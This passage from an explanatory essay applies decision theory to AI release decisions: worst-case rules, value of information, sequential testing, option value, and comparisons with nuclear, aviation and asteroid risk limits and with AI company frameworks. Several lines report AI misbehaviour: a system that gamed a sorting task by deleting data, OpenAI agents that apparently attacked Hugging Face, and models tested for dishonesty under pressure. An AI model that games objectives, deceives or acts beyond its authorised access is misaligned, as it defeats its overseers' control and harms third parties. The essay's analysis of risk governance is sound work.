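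Another reply is that the range should contain only values the evidence makes plausible, not every value it fails to rule out. Most defenders of these rules accept this, but someone then has to decide where the plausible values end. The worst-case rule favors release if the top of the range is 0.049% and delay if it is 0.051%. Even a carefully chosen range may be too low for catastrophe as a whole if it leaves out the unimagined disasters that worry Carpenter and colleagues.

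### Changing course after a test

Someone who uses a range can also make a plan and then abandon it without learning anything useful. Suppose for this example that the developer is sure the probability of catastrophe is 0.04%. Release has an expected loss of 0.8 units, so the developer plans to release.

Before releasing the model, the developer runs a test with two possible results, A and B. Harmless models give each result half the time. Dangerous models might give A anywhere from 10% to 90% of the time, and the developer has no idea where in that range the true figure lies. If the result is A, Bayes' theorem puts the probability of catastrophe between 0.008% and 0.072%. The worst-case expected loss from release is now 1.44 units, so the developer should delay. Result B gives the same range, so the developer should delay in that case too. The developer therefore knows in advance that either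 result will change its decision, and it would prefer not to see the result.

The developer could avoid this by committing to its original plan, but after seeing the result it would have to ignore the rule it claims to follow. In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider offered another solution. They showed that worst-case choices stay consistent if the original set of probabilities allows the worst belief after A to combine with the worst belief after B. The developer would then have to start with a range up to 0.072% instead of a precise 0.04%, and would delay from the beginning. Its choices would be consistent, but only because the prospect of an uninformative test had made it more cautious. The solution also requires knowing beforehand what the developer will learn and when.

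### Precaution for AI

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) uses the worst-case rule to argue that governments should regulate advanced AI now. He says that when a new technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, governments should choose the policy with the best worst case. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs. Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate much of existing law. Governments already act on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities.

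Tokson also argues that experts' estimates have some basis. AI systems already exceed human ability in narrow areas, and many have pursued the wrong goal, including one that learned to sort data quickly by deleting it. Humans have raised the extinction rate of other species to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level. He accepts that none of these cases closely matches an AI catastrophe, but thinks they are similar enough to support rough estimates of the probability of each step, which people can then multiply.

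Tokson's argument that uncertainty is no reason for inaction is convincing, but his use of the worst-case rule is less so. The rule doesn't depend on how likely the worst case is, yet he applies it only to "nontrivial" risks, so somebody must first judge that the probability is high enough. To support that judgment, he says that a majority of AI experts give at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similar. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, that was true only under some wordings of the question. Even so, anyone who accepts a probability close to 10% can justify considerable precautions by comparing expected losses, without the worst-case rule.

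Tokson also doesn't compare the worst case under regulation with the worst case without it. Regulation might, for example, delay a defense against a pandemic or leave a less careful country in the lead. This omission matters less for the policy he mentions, California's SB 1047, which would have set basic safety requirements for the largest models. The governor vetoed it later that month. If such requirements cost little and remove even a small part of a serious risk, most of these decision rules will favor them. A ban or a long pause costs much more, so the choice of decision rule matters more there.

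### Choosing one prior and varying it

Bayesians think the developer should give its best credences despite its doubts. The philosopher John Broome, whom Bradley and colleagues quote, advises policymakers facing climate change to keep using expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values." The developer can then see whether the decision changes under other reasonable credences over the same range:

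| Credence between 0.001% and 1% | Mean | Expected loss from release | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every value | 0.50% | 10 units | Delay |
| Equal for every tenfold step | 0.145% | 2.9 units | Delay |
| 90% on the bottom, 10% on the top | 0.101% | 2.0 units | Delay |
| A third as much for each tenfold step up | About 0.03% | 0.6 units | Release |
| 97% on the bottom, 3% on the top | 0.031% | 0.6 units | Release |

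Each row of the table gives one consistent way to choose. A developer that keeps using the same row and updates by Bayes' theorem will not reverse its plan after an uninformative test, and extending the range slightly makes little difference if the new values get little credence. However, the table can't show which row is right.

Hill objects that a single prior treats good and bad evidence alike. If a doctor puts the chance that a patient has a disease at two-thirds, the Bayesian recommendation is the same whether the tests agree or contradict one another, even if the treatment is invasive. Hill thinks a doctor could reasonably be more cautious when the tests conflict. A Bayesian can answer that conflicting results may be a good reason for another test. If that isn't possible, a patient with conflicting results has the same chance of benefiting from treatment as one whose tests agree, and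 withholding treatment because the evidence is worse does not improve that patient's prospects.

This answer is persuasive when two-thirds really is the doctor's best estimate, but weaker when the doctor chose the number only because somebody demanded one. Varying the prior leaves the developer with much less to judge, because it doesn't need a precise credence for every value between 0.001% and 1%. In the two-model case, it only needs to say whether its credence in the 1% risk is above or below about 5%, and a regulator can ask for the evidence behind that answer.

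## Waiting, testing and restarting

A developer that can't say whether its credence in the second model is above or below 5% may be able to learn more before it chooses. If it can, the spread of its estimates matters as well as their mean.

### The value of finding out

In the running example, a developer that must choose now should delay, with a loss of 1 unit. Suppose it could first learn which model is correct. It would release if the first model is correct, with an expected loss of 0.02 units, and delay if the second is. Its average loss would be

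0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.118

The value of information is the fall in expected loss from learning something before deciding. Here it is 1 − 0.118, or 0.882 units, so the developer should be willing to pay up to 88% of the cost of the delay for the answer. A developer certain that the probability is 0.101% would pay nothing. Uncertainty about the probability makes the answer valuable only if the answer could change the decision. If the two models gave 0.06% and 1%, delay would be better under both, so knowing which was correct would be worth nothing.

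Doctors face the same limit. In an example from the National Academies, the probability of disease would be 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. A doctor who would treat at 76% would treat after either result, so the test would not help with that decision.

Real tests also make mistakes. Suppose the expert campaign described earlier succeeds 90% of the time if the second model is correct and 10% of the time if the first is. The developer releases if the campaign fails and delays if it succeeds:

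| Correct model | Campaign | Probability | Action | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Fails | 81% | Release | 0.02 units |
| First | Succeeds | 9% | Delay | 1 unit |
| Second | Succeeds | 9% | Delay | 1 unit |
| Second | Fails | 1% | Release | 20 units |

The average loss is about 0.40 units, so the campaign is worth about 0.60. Half of the remaining loss comes from the outcome in the last row, which has only a 1% chance.

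### Release, test or hold back

Because tests use resources, the developer needs a rule for when to run one. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two such thresholds for doctors. The doctor withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below the testing threshold, treats without testing if it is above the test-treatment threshold, and otherwise tests and acts on the result.

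For the developer, holding back plays the part of treatment. Let *q* be its credence in the second model, *s* the chance that the campaign succeeds if that model is correct, *f* the chance that it succeeds if the first model is correct, and *k* the cost of the campaign. As before, *C*₁ is the cost of a false alarm and *C*₂ the cost of a miss. Compared with a developer that already knows the correct model, the extra expected losses are:

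- *qC*₂ for releasing untested
- (1 − *q*)*C*₁ for holding back untested
- *k* + *q*(1 − *s*)*C*₂ + (1 − *q*)*fC*₁ for testing and acting on the result

Setting the loss from testing equal to each of the other two gives the limits:

testing beats release if *q* > (*k* + *fC*₁)/(*sC*₂ + *fC*₁)

testing beats holding back if *q* < [(1 − *f*)*C*₁ − *k*]/[(1 − *f*)*C*₁ + (1 − *s*)*C*₂]

As calculated earlier, *C*₁ is 0.98 and *C*₂ is 19. If the campaign adds a loss of 0.1 units to that of any later delay, the developer should release without testing when its credence is below 1.2%, test between 1.2% and 28%, and hold back without testing above 28%. The single threshold of 0.05% for the catastrophe probability becomes a range from 0.0125% to 0.28%.

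The range of credences at which a campaign is worth running narrows as the campaign gets more expensive, and disappears when it costs about 0.75 units. Even a free campaign has no value if credence is below 0.6% or above 32%, because neither result would change the action.

### Testing until the answer is clear enough

The developer doesn't have to fix the number of campaigns beforehand. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem* recounts that analysts at Columbia University brought a problem of this kind to Abraham Wald during the Second World War. Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) describes the test he worked out, which proceeds one observation at a time. After each observation, the tester multiplies the odds by that observation's likelihood ratio and stops once the odds pass an upper or a lower limit.

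Wald's limits came from the error rates a tester would accept. Statisticians soon showed how to derive them from the losses instead, by working backward from the points where another observation costs more than it could save. For the developer, each failed campaign divides the odds of the second model by 9, and each successful one multiplies them by 9. If every campaign costs 0.1 units, the best rule is:

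| Campaigns so far | Credence in the second model | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Two more successes than failures | 90% | Hold back |
| One more success | 50% | Test again |
| Equal numbers | 10% | Test again |
| One more failure | 1.2% | Test again |
| Two more failures than successes | 0.14% | Release |

At a probability of 0.14%, releasing has an expected loss of about 0.05 units, less than the loss from running another campaign. At 50%, a developer with only one campaign left should hold back, but one that can keep testing should do so. The rule takes 2.4 campaigns on average and has an expected loss of 0.40 units, including the loss from running the campaigns, compared with 0.50 for exactly one campaign.

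The limits depend on the losses, so if a catastrophe were ten times as bad, the developer should release only after three more failures than successes. Two more successes than failures would still be enough to hold back. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

The rule assumes that the campaigns are independent, which is doubtful if the same team keeps trying the same tricks. It also requires the developer to count every campaign. Even if the second model is correct, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten campaigns fails, so a developer that reports only a failed one has provided very little evidence.

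### When one choice cannot be undone

A developer that delays a model's release can still release it later, but it may not be able to undo a release. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one after publishing its weights, the numbers that define the model.

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines the same asymmetry in decisions about land. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the argument with two periods. A planner can develop land now, which is irreversible, or preserve it for one period and learn what each use will be worth.

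Suppose, with invented numbers, that development will be worth 6 in the second period and preservation will be worth either 0 or 10, with equal probability. A planner who learns nothing compares 6 with an average of 5 and develops. A planner who learns first develops in one case and preserves in the other, for an average of 8. The difference of 2 is the option value. If *D* and *P* are the future values of development and preservation, and E means the average, it is

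E[max(*D*, *P*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*P*])

This can't be negative, because a planner can always ignore what they have learned. If developing a period early brings in an extra 1, the total is 7 for developing now and 8 for waiting. A planner who replaced the uncertain future values with their averages would develop now and lose 1 on average. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, have calculated that way.

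A wait can therefore be right even when the catastrophe probability is below the threshold. Suppose the developer's credence in the second model is only 3%, which gives a mean of 0.031%. Suppose also that a month's wait costs 0.2 units, on top of any later delay:

| Plan | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Release now, with no way back | 0.62 units |
| Wait a month, learn nothing, then release | 0.82 units |
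| Wait a month, learn which model is correct, then choose | 0.25 units |
| Release now, learn from a month of use, withdraw if the second model is correct | 0.07 units |

The last row assumes that the risk accrues evenly over two years and that withdrawal causes a loss of 1 unit and ends the danger. On those assumptions, releasing first is better than waiting, so the case for waiting depends on how reversible the release is. Switching a model off doesn't erase what an attacker has already learned from it, so a real withdrawal could remove much less of the risk.

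Economists use "option value" for two quantities: the value of learning to someone who waits, and the net value of waiting. Fisher treats the definitions as equivalent, but Traeger (2014) distinguishes them in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. The decision to wait depends on the net value. In the developer's case, learning saves 0.57 units and the month's delay loses 0.2, so the net value of waiting is 0.37 units.

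### What a pause should specify

A developer that pauses to learn should announce what it wants to find out, how it will test it, which results would end the pause, and the date by which it will decide even if the results are unclear. In the running example, it could run up to four campaigns, releasing if failures outnumber successes by two and delaying longer if successes outnumber failures by two. The deadline should be no more than about 4.4 months away, because at a loss of 0.2 units a month, even a perfect answer isn't worth a longer wait.

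If a developer pauses a model without saying what question it hopes to answer, people may treat the pause itself as evidence. A month without an incident shows little about a model that nobody is using. The developer learns something only if it runs tests, studies earlier incidents or improves the safeguards during that month.

The limits for stopping and restarting can differ because each change causes a loss of its own. Suppose withdrawing a model that customers already rely on adds a loss of 0.2 units and restoring it adds another 0.2. If the developer makes only one change, it should withdraw when its credence in the second model is above 5.9% and restore the model when its credence is below 3.9%. Between those values, it should leave things as they are. With a single limit of 4.9%, the developer would incur one of these losses whenever a small piece of evidence moved its credence across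 the limit.

The prospect of more evidence is another reason for different limits. A developer might stop briefly at a 2% credence in catastrophe because a round of testing is worthwhile at that level, but be right to release, still at 2%, once no useful test remains.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers already have explicit limits for this kind of decision. The asteroid 2024 YR4, first reported on 27 December 2024, was probably between 40 and 90 meters across. The International Asteroid Warning Network's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), issued on 29 January, gave a 1.3% probability of impact. An impact could have caused blast damage up to 50 kilometers away.

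The notice went out because the probability had passed 1%. That limit is one of three in SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat*, which the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group agreed in 2017:

| Action | Probability above | Size above | Impact within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a warning | 1% | 10 meters | Any period |
| Prepare on the ground | 10% | 20 meters | 20 years |
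| Start planning space missions | 1% | 50 meters | 50 years |

The group called its 1% limit a compromise between alarming people unnecessarily and warning them too late, and said that people and governments can understand the number. It did not calculate the limit from losses. Still, a low limit makes sense for a warning, which costs little, and for mission planning, which may need decades of lead time.

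The probability reached 3.1% on 18 February. According to Sky at Night Magazine, it fell to 1.5% the next day and 0.28% the day after. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025), dated 24 February, gave 0.004%.

The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) explained while the impact probability was rising that better observations were shrinking the region where the asteroid might be in 2032, so the Earth took up a larger share of it. Suppose the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere along a line 100 times as long as the Earth is wide, which gives a 1% chance of impact. New observations that rule out half of the line double the probability if the Earth is in the remaining half and reduce it to zero if it isn't.

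Such a rise is common, but if the estimates are well calibrated, an estimate that starts at 1.3% has at most a 1.3/3.1, or 42%, chance of ever reaching 3.1%. If the chance were higher, more than 1.3% of such asteroids would hit the Earth.

In January, IAWN said that telescopes could follow the asteroid until early April and again from June 2028. It expected that by early April the impact probability might reach a few tens of percent but would more likely fall below 1%. When the probability did fall below 1%, the network kept checking before it ended the alert.

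The collapse in the probability does not show that the warning was a mistake. Even at the peak, the chance of a miss was about 97%, and the limit led mainly to notices and further observation. A 1% limit for evacuating cities would have been much harder to defend.

Astronomers had three advantages that an AI developer may lack. They could watch the asteroid without stopping anything useful, their theory of orbits was well tested, and waiting a few weeks did not make the asteroid more dangerous.

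### When waiting does not help

The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delay is better than acting now only if it leads to a better-informed decision or makes the action more beneficial. If the developer runs no useful tests and improves no safeguards during a month's delay, the delay only adds a loss of 0.2 units.

Danger can also build up during the wait. Suppose thieves might steal the unreleased model, which adds a 0.01% chance of the same catastrophe each month. This adds another 0.2 units of expected loss a month and cuts the longest wait worth accepting for a perfect answer from 4.4 months to 2.2.

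Competitors may continue in the meantime. Gan's model of three AI companies combines their rivalry with the danger that builds up during a delay. It covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The danger per month is

(*h* + *k* × *v*) × *e*^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger from having systems of a given ability in use, *v* is the speed at which ability grows, *k* is the danger from each step up in ability, and *S* is accumulated safety knowledge. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of ability by about 64%. If *H* is the total danger over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*).

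Slowing down gives safety researchers more time before each new level, but it also adds months of exposure. Gan defines the value of a month as the net reduction in *H* from one more month. At racing speed it is about 0.083, which would lower a 75% probability of catastrophe to about 73%.

Each company compares that benefit with the loss from arriving a month later. Gan puts the loss at 0.0275, of which 0.0025 comes from waiting longer for the payoff and 0.025 from a worse chance of winning the market. Because each company counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, it accepts another month only if its value is at least three times 0.0275, or about 0.083. Under a common rule, no company gains or loses position and the companies count all of the danger, so they should accept another month whenever its value is above 0.0025.

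| Arrangement | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows to the common pace and the others respond | Differs by company | 57% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 69 months | 6% |

The 6% would fall to about 4% if every company also put 25% of its computing power into safety research instead of 5%.

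If only one company holds back, the reduction is just 27% of what the common rule achieves. Its two rivals cut the share of computing power they use to build stronger models only from 50% to 35%, and their systems keep adding danger. In the model, a voluntary promise by all three companies would not last, because each would gain by breaking it.

Even so, a fall of 18 percentage points, from 75% to 57%, is far larger than the 0.02 points in the earlier example of a developer that pauses alone. That example assumed competitors would soon create nearly all of the same danger. In Gan's model, each company adds its own danger, so restraint by one removes part of the total. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on whether one careless company is enough to cause the feared disaster.

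Gan also finds that the companies would slow to the common pace if each published all its findings immediately, since none could get ahead. In practice, publication is slower and less complete, and it reaches foreign rivals. Publication also can't be undone, so it gives up the option value of waiting.

The inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the rivalry so that the companies would race at that speed. If the probability at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the value of a month at racing speed falls from 0.083 to 0.017, and the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%.

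The result depends even more on how quickly safety research makes AI less dangerous, a rate nobody has measured. Gan fitted that rate to the AI Futures Project's judgment that regulation could lower the risk from 75% to 40%. If safety knowledge did not grow, an extra month would only add exposure, and the companies would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

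## Risk limits in use: nuclear power, aviation and frontier AI

Nuclear and aviation regulators publish numerical limits on risk and expect companies to show that they meet them. AI companies mostly set limits on what a model can do. Neither older industry derived its main limit directly from losses, but both have better ways than AI companies of checking the risk estimates they compare with that limit.

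### Nuclear power

After the Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission and an inquiry group at the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) urged the NRC to explain how safe reactors should be, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. In a 1986 policy statement, the NRC set two objectives. An average person's risk of prompt death from an accident at a nearby reactor should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The risk of cancer death from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer. The statement was not a regulation, but in 1990 the commissioners told their staff to use the goals to define "how safe is safe enough" (NRC 1998).

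The 0.1% comes from a comparison with other risks, not from weighing losses. If 5 people in 10,000 die in accidents each year, the first limit is 5 in 10 million a year. This limit is the same whether a thousand or a million people live near the plant, although the expected number of deaths is a thousand times higher with a million. Van Dantzig's formula for dikes, by contrast, allows less risk where a flood would cause greater losses. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a risk that just meets the nuclear limit would be worth $5 a year to each person living near the plant.

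An earlier proposal did include losses. In 1980 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards suggested a ceiling of 10 delayed cancer deaths for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of nuclear power, with a goal of fewer than 2. The committee estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill 10 to 200 people for the same output. It also wanted plants to keep improving their safety as long as this cost no more than $1 million per cancer death prevented, or $5 million per early death. This resembles van Dantzig's rule of raising a dike until the next meter costs more than it saves.

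The committee gave large accidents extra weight through a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2. If this is an exponent on the number of early deaths, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as much as about 4,000 accidents that kill one person each.

For decisions about individual plants, the NRC uses two frequencies that engineers can calculate more easily than deaths. One is the frequency of core damage, and the other is the frequency of a large release of radioactivity before people nearby can be protected. The limits are in NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), usually called Regulatory Guide 1.174. They apply when a company wants to change a plant in a way that could raise its risk:

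| Per reactor per year | Core damage | Large early release |
|---|---|---|
| The NRC will consider an increase without a calculation of the plant's total risk | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in 10 million |
| The NRC will consider an increase only if the plant's total is below the last row | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| The NRC will not normally consider an increase | Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in a million |
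| Limit on the plant's total | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Core damage can occur without killing anyone if the containment holds. But the advisory committee considered preventing core damage so important that in 1998 it recommended making the 1 in 10,000 figure a fundamental goal, according to NRC (2000).

Operating experience can test these limits only slowly. If 100 reactors all just met the core-damage limit, they would have about one core-damage accident a century. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year would take about 30,000 reactor-years without core damage, or 300 years for those 100 reactors. Engineers therefore calculate the frequency from the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. Many of these rates are based on long records, but engineers still have to model how the failures combine. WASH-1400, the first large study of this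 kind, badly understated its uncertainty.

### Means first, other doubts separately

The NRC tells companies to start by comparing mean values with the limits, as the developer in the running example should do with its threshold. The mean must account for uncertainty about inputs such as failure rates, and for any competing models the analysts included in the calculation.

It must also allow for errors that several parts share. Suppose a plant has two identical valves, and its analysts give 90% credence to a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 and 10% to 1 in 100. The mean failure probability for one valve is 0.19%. Squaring this gives a probability of 3.6 in a million that both fail. But the same failure probability applies to both valves, whichever one is correct, so the right mean is 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.01², or about 11 in a million. This is three times as high, even if the valves fail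 independently for any given failure probability.

In its NUREG-1855 guidance, the NRC divides knowledge uncertainty into three kinds. Parameter uncertainty concerns the values of the inputs, and using the mean accounts for it. Model uncertainty concerns how to represent parts of the problem, such as how operators behave in an emergency. Completeness uncertainty concerns what the analysis leaves out. For example, nobody has a method for calculating how much a badly run organization adds to a plant's risk.

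Companies deal with model uncertainty by replacing an important assumption with a reasonable alternative and checking whether the result still meets the limit. An alternative is reasonable if experts broadly accept it and it is at least as well supported as the original assumption. For missing scenarios, companies can calculate an upper bound or argue that the omission doesn't matter. They can also redesign the proposed change so that it doesn't affect anything the analysis left out.

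This check can be stricter than comparing the mean with the limit. Suppose the developer's credence in its second model is 3%, so the mean is 0.031%, below its 0.05% threshold. If an equally good analysis puts the risk under that model at 2% instead of 1%, the mean under that analysis is 0.061%, and the release fails the check. But if the developer gives the two analyses equal credence, the overall mean is 0.046%, and release still has the lower expected loss.

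The NRC avoids much of this difficulty because it does not automatically refuse an application that fails a check. It calls the boundaries "indicative," examines an application more closely as the numbers approach them, and lets a company make up for doubt by monitoring the change or introducing it gradually. It also requires several layers of protection whatever the calculated risk. Companies that approve their own changes do not get the same flexibility, and must go to the NRC for approval if their numbers exceed the limits.

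### Aviation

The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses a much lower limit. Since 1988 it has expected a failure condition that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" to have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*).

AMC 25.1309, the European guidance on the equivalent rule, explains where the number comes from. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a total of 1 in 10 million per flight-hour for all system failures. They assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the total equally among them, which gives 1 in a billion per flight-hour for each.

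The limit therefore comes from an accident record and a round number, not from a loss function. Still, a rough calculation of losses gives a plausible result. At 1 in 10 million per flight-hour, an aircraft with 200 people aboard has 0.00002 expected deaths an hour if everyone dies in such an accident. At $10 million a life, removing that risk would be worth $200 an hour, or $1 an hour per person.

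Airlines can check the total against experience. If they fly 50 million hours a year, a rate of 1 in 10 million per flight-hour means about five accidents a year, which is enough to notice if the rate doubles or halves over a decade. The one-in-a-billion limit for a single failure condition is too low to check this way, because by the rule of three it would take 3 billion flight-hours without that failure.

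Engineers instead combine the failure rates of separate parts. Two independent systems that each fail once in 100,000 hours would both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if 1 failure in 1,000 has a cause that disables both systems, they would fail together about once in 100 million hours, ten times as often as the limit allows. The estimate depends almost entirely on how rare such shared causes are.

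The FAA also uses a rule that no single failure should cause loss of life. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives this rule as an example of a safety goal. Because the rule contains no probability, it still offers some protection if the calculated probability is wrong.

### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

A risk threshold limits the probability and size of harm, while a capability threshold limits what an AI system can do, such as how much it can help someone make a biological weapon. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that AI companies had begun to set capability thresholds but had no clear limits on risk. They recommended that companies first choose a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

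Koessler and colleagues wanted risk thresholds to inform companies' decisions but not determine them, because developers can test a model's abilities more reliably than they can estimate how likely it is to cause a disaster. A risk threshold still helps justify the capability threshold, makes it harder for companies to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate, and lets them change their safeguards without changing the goal. Koessler and colleagues thought risk thresholds should have more influence if risk estimates became more reliable.

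The running example shows how the conversion works and why it is difficult. In the developer's three-step chain, a user gets past the safeguards, the model's help is enough to produce a weapon, and an attack becomes a catastrophe. The developer can test the second step. The highest acceptable probability for that step is the 0.05% threshold divided by the product of the other two:

| Assumption about the other two steps | Their product | Highest acceptable chance that the model's help is enough |
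|---|---|---|
| Second model (10% and 50%) | 5% | 1% |
| First model (1% and 5%) | 0.05% | 100% |
| 90% credence in the first model, 10% in the second | 0.545% | About 9% |

The developer needs no capability threshold if the first model is correct, and a strict one if the second is. A developer that announces only its capability threshold is still assuming something about the other two steps, but outsiders can't see what.

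The recommendation has not become normal practice. In April 2026 Ziosi and colleagues reported that AI companies still mostly use capability thresholds to decide which risks to accept. Some treat crossing a threshold as a reason to stop, and others as a signal to add particular safeguards. Either way, it is hard to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient when the threshold isn't tied to a probability of harm.

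### The EU Code of Practice

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) sets out how companies can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which the law describes as posing "systemic risk."

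Under Commitment 4, a company must describe and justify in advance how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each main risk, it must define measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Adding risk estimates to these tiers is optional. The company must then explain how the tiers keep each risk and the overall risk acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, the company must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and reassess the risk before proceeding.

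The commitment sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. A separate measure requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but a label such as "moderate" is enough. Ranges for the probability and the cost in euros are optional. A company can therefore follow the code without revealing whether its estimate is closer to 0.001% or 1%.

The code has stricter requirements for uncertainty. Companies must include a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model after testing, tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, safeguards that users get around, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. But the code does not specify how large the margin should be, only that it should be "appropriate."

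A developer could calculate how much to allow for abilities that testers missed. Suppose tests suggest a 5% chance that the model's help is enough to produce a weapon, and the limit is about 9%, as in the last row of the table. Suppose there is also a 1 in 5 chance that the testers missed most of the model's ability and the true figure is 30%. The mean is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30%, or 10%, which is above the limit, so the developer should delay. If allowing for missed abilities always doubles the test result in this way, halving the limit for test results to about 4.6% would correct for them. Halving it again for uncertainty would count the same doubt twice.

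Companies must also send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why they think the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that reasoning. The second requirement is especially useful because it resembles the earlier advice to state which changes would move an estimate across the threshold. The report must also describe the safety margin and how the company decided to proceed.

### What company frameworks contain

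*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, late 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere in the group would have scored 54%.

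These scores measure written commitments, not how safely the companies behave. They also depend on the criteria the reviewers chose, which came from a framework that one reviewer, Siméon Campos, had helped to write. Another group, AI Lab Watch, used different criteria and gave Meta 5%, compared with 21% in this review.

No company's policy stated an acceptable level of risk as a combination of probability and severity. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not give an acceptable probability. xAI named more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. Google DeepMind referred to "severe harm" without defining it. Without a probability, nobody can calculate an expected loss or tell whether a decision followed the policy.

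They also report that no company set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as the share of attacks that may succeed. This seems too strong, because xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 set two numerical conditions for deployment. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

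Publishing these numbers makes xAI's policy easier to check, but neither is a limit on risk. If the developer in the running example adopted the first condition and expected 1,000 serious attempts at misuse, up to 50 attempts could get an answer. To stay below its 0.05% threshold, the developer would need fewer than 1 in 100,000 of those answers to lead to a catastrophe, and xAI's test provides no evidence about that. The second condition allows a model to be dishonest almost half the time on a test designed to provoke dishonesty. Unless the test results are linked to some harm, it is hard to say whether one half is too high, or even too low.

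Some companies measure a model's risk relative to what is already available. Anthropic's policy at the time of the review allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a competitor had released an equally dangerous model without them, because Anthropic's model would then add little risk. This reasoning has some merit, since delaying a release helps only to the extent that it reduces risk. But if each of ten successive models adds 0.04 percentage points of risk, every release is below the developer's threshold while the total risk rises by 0.4 points. Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies also use different baselines, including human performance, their own previous models and their competitors' models.

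They also note that companies usually decide whether each risk is acceptable separately, and that it is unclear how to judge the total. Suppose a model could cause five kinds of catastrophe, each with a probability of 0.03% and a loss of 2,000 units. Each probability is below the 0.05% threshold, but the five risks together have an expected loss of 3 units, compared with a loss of 1 unit from a delay that removes them all. The developer should therefore compare the total probability with the threshold if the losses are equal, or the total expected loss with the loss from delay if they are not.

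### The decisions of 2026

Several companies changed their safety policies or held models back in 2026, which offers some evidence about what decides such cases.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on February 24. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. A loss function could support this change, because a pause may remove little risk when a rival is close behind. But that argument needs estimates of the risk with and without the pause, which a competitor's position alone doesn't provide.

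In July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI then put a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for deployment. On September 1, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to cross the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. It began releasing the model two days later but limited access to the full cyber capabilities.

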